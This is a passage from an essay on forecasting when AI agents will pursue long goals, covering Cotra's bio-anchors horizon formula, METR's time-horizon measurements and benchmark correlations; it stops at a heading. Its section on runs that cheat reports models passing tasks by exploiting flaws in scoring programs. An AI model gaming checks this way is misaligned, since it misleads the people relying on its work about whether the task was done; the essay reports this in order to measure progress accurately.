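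Erdil developed the point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He appeared with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained about one major capability for every three orders of magnitude of growth in training computation. He thought perhaps three or four more were possible before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. At that rate, AI would gain about one more major capability before reaching that point. In a conversation with Barnett, Erdil guessed that it would be something other than agency, perhaps the ability to handle long contexts or to work properly with images and sound.

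Their estimate of how much computation each new capability takes depends on how people count capabilities. Someone who lists conversation, programming and mathematics separately counts more capabilities for the same computation, and so expects the next one to take less. Patel raised a different problem. He said that once a company had trained a large language model, turning it into a chatbot took about 1% more computation, and teaching it to reason also seemed to have taken only a small fraction of the total. Perhaps adding agency would take just as little.

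Besiroglu answered that the last step looks easy only because so much came before it. A developer trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and ways to make the trained model fast enough to use. He conceded that agency might also look simple in hindsight.

A forecaster who starts from today's models needs to know how hard the last step is, since companies have already completed the others. Patel's low estimate is therefore the relevant one, if language models are the right foundation. Erdil wasn't sure that they were. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but its approach did not work very well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics.

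He had some evidence that a basic ingredient was missing. Colin Fraser, who posts tests of language models' limits online, gave models a set of numbered files, one of which contained a password. Each command cost a dollar, and the instructions said that if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Models that could do advanced mathematics opened files at random until they found the password.

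In another version, the password could be in any of ten files and was worth three dollars. The first look cost a dollar and had a one-in-ten chance of winning three dollars, for an expected return of 30 cents. The best move was not to play, but the models usually played. These tasks were short, so poor memory over long periods can't explain the failures. Erdil suspected that the same models might have solved the problem if someone had set it as a puzzle. He expected developers to fix any example that people pointed out, which makes such tests poor guides to later models.

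Erdil returned to evolution largely because he saw no reliable trend in agency to extend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) writes that forecasters can either extrapolate from what AI does now or reason from the brain's resources, the supply of training data and how hard it is to tell whether a system has succeeded. The most detailed model of the problem centres on that last factor.

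### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it. (TAI is transformative AI.) Ajeya Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, and called it "biological anchors" because she used the human brain and its evolution as reference points. For her main group of estimates she used this formula:

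training computation = F × H × N, where N = K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- N is the number of samples needed. It grows with P, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and from existing systems.

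The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the example of a true-or-false question about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For a customer-service system, Cotra thought the horizon would be shorter than the average call, because most good replies depend only on what the customer has just said.

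The horizon is therefore not the same as the length of the task. A match of the computer game Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes. The system was so good at fast combat that its mediocre overall strategy hardly mattered.

Cotra used the formula to explain why no AI had yet learned to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds) and a model smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes about 65 billion samples and 2 × 10^25 operations. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, more than anyone was likely to spend on the skill.

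### Why the horizon might be years

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. She argued for a long horizon partly because machines learned much more slowly than people. DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. She expected that a transformative model would need to learn almost as efficiently as a human, since it would have to pick up new jobs or new fields of research as it worked.

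She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning method by hand. They would more likely have to train a model to become good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals, with feedback about once a generation, after months or years. If it takes that long to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one, each sample requires an enormous amount of computation.

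A system also learns many things at once, most of them quickly, and the effective horizon is a kind of average over them. Cotra's toy example is a creature that has to learn to control its limbs, which gives feedback at every step, and to discover that walking left is rewarded after 10,000 steps. The average horizon is about 100 steps if one sample in a hundred concerns which direction to walk, and about two steps if only one in 10,000 does.

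She also considered a mixture in which a fixed share of training goes to one-second behaviours, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second behaviours, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a 20% share gives 4.4 years. Nobody knew the right share, so the model could support almost any view of how hard goal pursuit is.

Cotra divided the possibilities into three ranges and gave each a probability. She assigned the remaining 35% to other ways of using the biological comparison and to the chance that all of them were too low.

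| Effective horizon | Middle of the range | Cotra's probability | Median training computation | Rough date at 3.6× a year | Rough date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium: 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long: 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 15% | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |

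The dates are simple calculations, not Cotra's own. They start from the roughly 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assume steady growth in "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives both growth rates. Cotra expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and the rate measured later was 10.7.

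Cotra's overall forecast was later than the first column of dates suggests, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She expected hardware prices to level off eventually and assumed that spending on a single training run would not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP.

### From one minute to one week

Suppose, as Cotra did, that a transformative model does F = 10^16 operations per subjective second, about ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and has P = 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of samples is then

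N = 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

With a horizon of one minute, training takes 10^16 × 60 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 4 × 10^32 operations. With a horizon of one week it takes about 4 × 10^36. The model is the same size and needs the same number of samples, but each sample lasts 10,080 times as long.

If effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, the date becomes ln 10,080 / ln *g* years later. At Cotra's growth factor of 3.6, the delay is a little over seven years, from about 2037 to 2044. At a factor of 10.7, it is just under four years, from 2029 to 2033. Cotra expected slower growth after 2025, about 2.5 times a year when calculated from the assumptions in Epoch AI's summary, and at that rate the delay would be ten years.

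Because computation grows exponentially, a ten-thousandfold increase in the difficulty of learning delays the forecast date by less than a decade in most cases. For the same reason, Astral Codex Ten suggests that the choice of horizon mattered little to Cotra's final date. The model spans about twelve orders of magnitude, and keeping only the middle estimate barely changes the result. However, the horizon almost entirely determines the gap between reasoning and goal pursuit. If expert reasoning needs only one-minute feedback and running a project needs one-week feedback, the model implies a gap of four to ten years, depending on how fast computation grows.

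### Cheaper ways to learn long tasks

Cotra herself listed ways in which developers might avoid training models over long horizons. A model could imitate people who already know how to run long projects, or human judges could reward each step that usually leads to a good result. She compared the second method to raising children, who brush their teeth for a parent's approval long before they can care about how their teeth will be at 50.

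Developers might also train models to perform short steps of reasoning and chain many of those steps together. Some skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, as someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones.

The most optimistic view she described is that predicting text teaches a model nearly everything it needs for long tasks. The model gets immediate feedback on every word of a document, so the horizon is very short. The concepts it learns transfer to long tasks, so it needs only a little extra training to do them. Patel's point about the 1% is a later version of this claim.

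Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. One example from the dispute, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, is AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players in the 2010s. In 2006, researchers were only just working out how to train networks with several layers, so for practical purposes no amount of computation would have let them match AlphaGo. But if better algorithms only steadily reduced the computation needed for training, 8 to 16 times as much computation should have been enough.

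Yudkowsky concluded from this objection that transformative AI would arrive before Cotra's date. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones and would probably find them before then. The objection could also have supported later forecasts, since no one can predict when a discovery will be made.

According to Astral Codex Ten, he was basically right about the direction but not the cause, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected and no wholly new approach had replaced them by 2026. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

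Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger objection to the horizon estimate than to the date. The formula assumes that the number of samples depends on the model's size in the same way for every skill. A new training method could change that relationship for long tasks but not for short ones. Erdil expects something like this. He told Barnett that larger versions of the same models probably wouldn't solve agency, and that somebody would find a new method and then scale it up, as had happened with reasoning.

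### What training on reasoning and tools has shown

From late 2024, AI companies put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Companies then extended the method to tasks in which the model uses tools, for instance to edit files and run tests.

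Both kinds of training resemble Cotra's less compute-intensive routes more than they resemble evolution. The attempts are short compared with a human generation, and an automatic check supplies the feedback. Yet in 2026 the trained systems could work through tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day, according to Astral Codex Ten, which relies on measurements by the research organisation METR.

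The formula shows roughly how surprising this is. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10^29 operations by 2026. A model of the size Cotra assumed, with a one-hour horizon, would need about 2 × 10^34, roughly 100,000 times as much. So either such tasks don't need so large a model, or the effective horizon is far shorter than the tasks, or both. This is evidence against the simplest pessimistic assumption, that a model must be that large and must train on a great many hour-long attempts before it can do an hour's work.

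It counts for less against Cotra's reason for expecting long horizons. She was concerned with learning unfamiliar skills efficiently, and software tasks are among the most familiar tasks for a model trained on the internet. Patel made a similar argument when he told Erdil that winning at StarCraft already showed agency over a meaningful period. Erdil replied that a system can be a good agent in one narrow environment without having the general skill.

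Cotra moved her median forward to 2040 in 2022, before most of this had happened. One reason she gave was that meta-learning might be unnecessary, which made short-horizon training look more plausible. She was also by then considering a lower bar, a system that could automate AI research, which would not need every human skill. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, adjusted her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median of 2036 for when the necessary computation would become available. Neither date by itself is evidence about the horizon, because faster progress in algorithms would bring both forward whatever the horizon was.

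### Learning on the job

People who still think goal pursuit is the harder problem now put less weight on evolution and more on what happens after training. In a June 2025 essay, Patel named the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. A new employee is often not much use at first, but becomes valuable over months by building up context, noticing mistakes and picking up small improvements. A language model starts each session with the same parameters as the last. Patel had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He found that the models were passable at tasks such as rewriting transcripts but couldn't get better at them as a human assistant would.

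Patel compared trying to improve a model by rewriting its prompt to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone either. No pupil will learn to play from those instructions, however good they become.

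Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view on Patel's podcast in October 2025, when he said that working agents would take about a decade. He said that current agents lacked, among other things, continual learning and the ability to use a computer well and handle more than text. He was also scathing about reinforcement learning, in which a model may work on a problem for many minutes and be scored only on the final result. Training then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. This is the long-horizon problem again, since a single result gives less information about each step as attempts get longer.

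Erdil also points to the difficulty of getting data. Evolution could test designs in the real world for billions of years, while companies have limited time and money. A developer can check a million mathematical proofs overnight, but finding out whether a million business plans worked takes much longer. As Erdil told Patel, there is very little good training data for many human skills.

The first of two good replies is that a long project rarely needs a single worker who can carry it from start to finish. Astral Codex Ten points out that most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. The post suggests that the average employee of an AI company may not stay a full year, in which case a series of people with short horizons is already doing valuable work. It also reports that the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, estimates that AI could seriously speed up its own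 development once its horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months. That would rule out the top of Cotra's long range for the systems that matter most to a forecast.

However, the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who leaves after ten months has spent that time learning on the job, and the successor will spend the first few weeks doing the same. Dividing a project shortens the time over which any one worker has to plan, but each worker must still be able to learn an unfamiliar workplace, which is the ability Patel says is missing.

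The other reply is that a system can keep its memory outside its parameters. Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026 with a tool for storing screenshots, and an agent in an office can keep notes, search old messages and reread them before each task. If a model can take in months of such material at once, it may not need to change its parameters. Barnett believed in 2025 that solving long context alone would unlock a great deal of value, because most jobs depend on accumulated background. Erdil agreed that it could easily be worth trillions of dollars a year, though he thought common sense and carrying out plans were separate problems.

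Notes are a good substitute for experience when the lesson can be written down, such as which client dislikes phone calls or which test always fails on Mondays, but a poor one for skills that take practice, such as playing the saxophone. Much of what people learn in office work can be written down, so agents will probably become useful there well before anyone solves continual learning. A forecast for "any job that can be done remotely" also has to cover skills that are hard to learn from notes, so it is reasonable to put that date several years later.

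## What does the trend in task length measure, and how far can it be extended?

Erdil argued from evolution because he saw no reliable trend in agency to extend. Many other forecasters rely on a trend from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has charted the time horizons of AI models since March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns how soon feedback arrives in training. Horizons on METR's chart have risen from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. If they measure goal pursuit, forecasters can estimate directly when it will arrive, without assuming that it arrives together with human-level reasoning.

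### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks that call for skills in research or software engineering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
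2. It connects a model to tools through software called a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

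Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. If β is 0.4, the model has a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 31% chance of completing one four times as long. The 80% horizon is h / 2^(1.39/β), so it falls further below the 50% horizon as β gets smaller.

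According to METR, the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Claude's 72 hours in Mt. Moon in Pokémon therefore did not show that it had a 72-hour horizon. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems also counts as a one-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

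### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
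| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not reported |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revision METR published in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take.

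In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of progress at recent rates.

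To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because, by early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

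METR addressed this problem on 20 November 2026 with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both headline figures are second-hand, and the first is very round, so they support only rough arithmetic.

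### Which doubling time?

METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The four-month doubling time that some reports of the November update give as the original estimate applies to a later part of the chart. METR's January revision puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered METR's task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress look faster. The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

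The trend also depends on its starting date. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and its horizon was only about half a doubling longer. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that slow period.

Some doublings of task length are much harder for AI models than others, but forecasters who count doublings assume each is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that let the relationship between length and difficulty bend. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

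The table fits Fithian's finding. The horizon doubled about every 2.6 months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly across the easy stretch of the scale, and about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison uses only three models, and the first reasoning models also appeared during the first period, which may explain some of the speed. But if Fithian is right, the 89-day doubling time partly reflects the easy stretch, which the leading models have now passed, and a doubling time near four months is a better guide to what comes next.

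Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in these times. METR averages only successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look too short, since many of the people who would have taken longest failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. The analysis had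 no data to check this.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, or one work week, takes about 2.1 doublings.

| Doubling time | Period behind it | From 16 hours in April 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
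|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 10 months (February 2027) | 6 months (March 2027) |
| about 4 months | since 2023 | 14 months (June 2027) | 8 months (May 2027) |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 22 months (February 2028) | 13 months (October 2027) |

The 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was a lower bound. If its true horizon was 32 hours, the dates in the third column would come three to six months earlier. If the human task times are off by a factor of 2.3, each date would move by about four to eight months, depending on the doubling time.

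The calculation also assumes that the rate won't change. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January revision, gives a reason to expect a slowdown. AI companies have been increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November reports is longer than 89 days, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

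Growth could speed up instead if AI helps to build its successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that judgment. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

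### Runs that cheat

A model can pass an automatic check without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR tries to catch such runs and rescore them. Some of the tasks it changed or removed in January 2026 had been easy to cheat on.

How runs that involve cheating are scored can change a forecast. Suppose a model's horizon is 10 hours if cheating counts as failure and 40 hours if it counts as success. These estimates are two doublings apart, which is eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A gap like this is most likely when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model, because a handful of runs can then determine where the success curve crosses 50%.

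Counting cheating attempts as failures is better for most forecasts, since an employer who asks for a working program gains nothing from code that only passes the test by cheating. But this may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating.

### Half the time or four times in five?

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart which demands only 50% says nothing about reliable performance. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way in 2025 to convert one level of reliability into another. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a substance with a fixed half-life:

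P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's chance of success, P, is 50% on a task of length h, 25% on one twice as long and 12.5% on one three times as long. Setting P to 0.8 gives a task length of t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8), so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

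Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test of Ord's model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's prediction for GPT-5 is also too high. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's measurements of 137 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, which the model predicts would be 44 minutes.

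Chance could explain part of the larger miss. The confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and if the true 50% horizon were 110 minutes, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to what METR found. The regularisation mistake is too small to explain the miss. Even if correcting it lowered the 50% horizon by 20%, the model would still predict 74 minutes.

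Misses of this kind are also to be expected, because tasks of equal length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same 50% risk of failure, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64 and all fail on one in 64. Some short tasks are beyond the model, which lowers its 80% horizon, while some long ones are easy for it, which raises its success rate on long tasks. For an eight-hour task, the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two measured horizons gives a 43% chance of success, and Ord's formula gives 32%.

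No fixed multiple converts a 50% horizon into an 80% one, though errors may still build up at a constant rate within a single task, as Ord supposed. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is much closer to Ord's ratio.

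METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, which is reasonable for the series as a whole but a poor guide to changes from one model to the next. If the similarity holds, a forecaster who requires 80% success should expect models to reach tasks of a working month log₂(16 / 4), or two, doublings later, which is about eight months at one doubling every four months. METR can't yet say much about 99% reliability, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

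### What tidy tasks leave out

METR chooses self-contained, clearly specified tasks whose success a program can check. This makes the comparison between people and models fair, but it leaves out much of what makes long work hard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's 2025 list of ways its tasks differ from real work. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that at work, what needs doing is sometimes unclear, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job is any good.

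METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

METR tested one of these omissions, limited resources, in July 2026 with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. Two made no real progress, the best two gained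 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The agents were good value for small improvements, but people got more out of larger budgets.

Some evidence on untidy work comes from AI companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

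Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the METR chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure up for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

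The 50% horizon appears to have grown much faster than the 80% horizon. If METR's curve is drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the middle of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. On the same curves, the 80% horizon is 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures are well below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the estimates suggest that Naam and METR can both be right about growth, because agents were improving quickly on long tasks they used to fail while still failing some short ones.

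Context probably explains much of the remaining gap in level. Naam reports an estimate that experts in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If so, a 40-hour METR task might take an OpenAI researcher as little as four hours, which is fairly close to the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work. But a factor of ten cannot close a 33-fold gap at 80%, so untidiness seems to reduce agents' 80% horizon more than their 50% horizon. Epoch AI's staff also found the work of AI models unreliable in November, when they gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

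### Goal pursuit or technical skill?

When METR announced its method in 2025, it wrote that agents seemed to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lacked the skills for single steps. On that view, the horizon largely measures goal pursuit. METR's long tasks fit the definition of goal pursuit, because the agent has to work towards an outcome through many steps and get past each obstacle.

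GPT-5's results complicate the idea that agents fail long tasks mainly because they lose track of what they're doing. If that were the main problem, an agent should sometimes finish by chance, but GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks of about two hours on every attempt. Many of those tasks probably contained a step it couldn't do at all. It completed others every time, which suggests that length alone wasn't much of an obstacle. A consistent failure could also come from choosing the same bad plan each time, so the pattern doesn't prove a lack of technical skill. A cleaner test would give a model the steps of a failed task one at a time, with all the context it needs for each. If it completed every step separately, the difficulty would be in planning the steps and keeping track of them.

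The November update suggests that judgment is a separate ability from persistence. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also had the models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Scoring an argument takes few actions, so a model has little chance to lose track of the task, and extra persistence would hardly help. Newsroom America gives the likely reason for the difference: reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as it does when someone chooses a research direction.

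A model that cheats by getting round a scoring program can still be pursuing a goal, since it has worked towards a passing score and dealt with the obstacles. METR counts this as failure because the outcome was wrong. The time horizon therefore reflects persistence, technical skill and willingness to do the task as intended, and nobody has worked out how much each has contributed to its growth.

The horizon is best treated as a measure of goal pursuit under favourable conditions, where someone else has chosen the goal, a program can check the result and no other people are involved. Under those conditions, the length of tasks agents can complete has grown from a few minutes to about a week in three and a half years, which is strong evidence against forecasts that put competent agents decades away. If the trend continues, then during 2027 or early 2028 agents will likely become able to finish,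 about half the time, well-specified software projects that take a person a working month. The trend can't be used to predict when agents will be able to run a research programme, because that also involves deciding which results are worth having.

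## Do reasoning and goal pursuit improve together on tests?

Reasoning is easier to measure than goal pursuit, because exam questions take little work to write and grade. If a single underlying ability drives both, a forecaster can use the trend in reasoning scores to predict a date for goal pursuit. That doesn't work if the two have merely risen during the same years, because progress on one could stall while the other continued.

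### One ranking for most tests

Epoch AI compared models' scores on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. For each pair of benchmarks it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The median correlation was 0.73. It was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79), so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

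A correlation of 0.68 leaves room for many exceptions, because one ranking accounts for only about 46% of the variation in the other (0.68 squared). Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger set of scores. With two benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, each model can be plotted as a point, with one score on each axis. If models that are good at one are also good at the other, the points form a long, thin diagonal cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, which is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. Each additional benchmark adds a dimension, but the procedure stays the same.

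For two benchmarks with the same spread of scores and a positive correlation *r*, the first component captures (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance. This share ranges from half, if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, to all of it, if they are perfectly correlated. With dozens of uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture only a small share. In Epoch AI's data it captured about half, which is strong evidence of a common pattern.

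The weights in this component were all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a weight of 0.30. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, had a weight of 0.23, and Balrog, in which models play games, had a weight of 0.27. The common pattern therefore covers some goal pursuit as well as question answering. However, Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the results of similar models, which may make the models look more consistent than they are.

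### When everything rises at once

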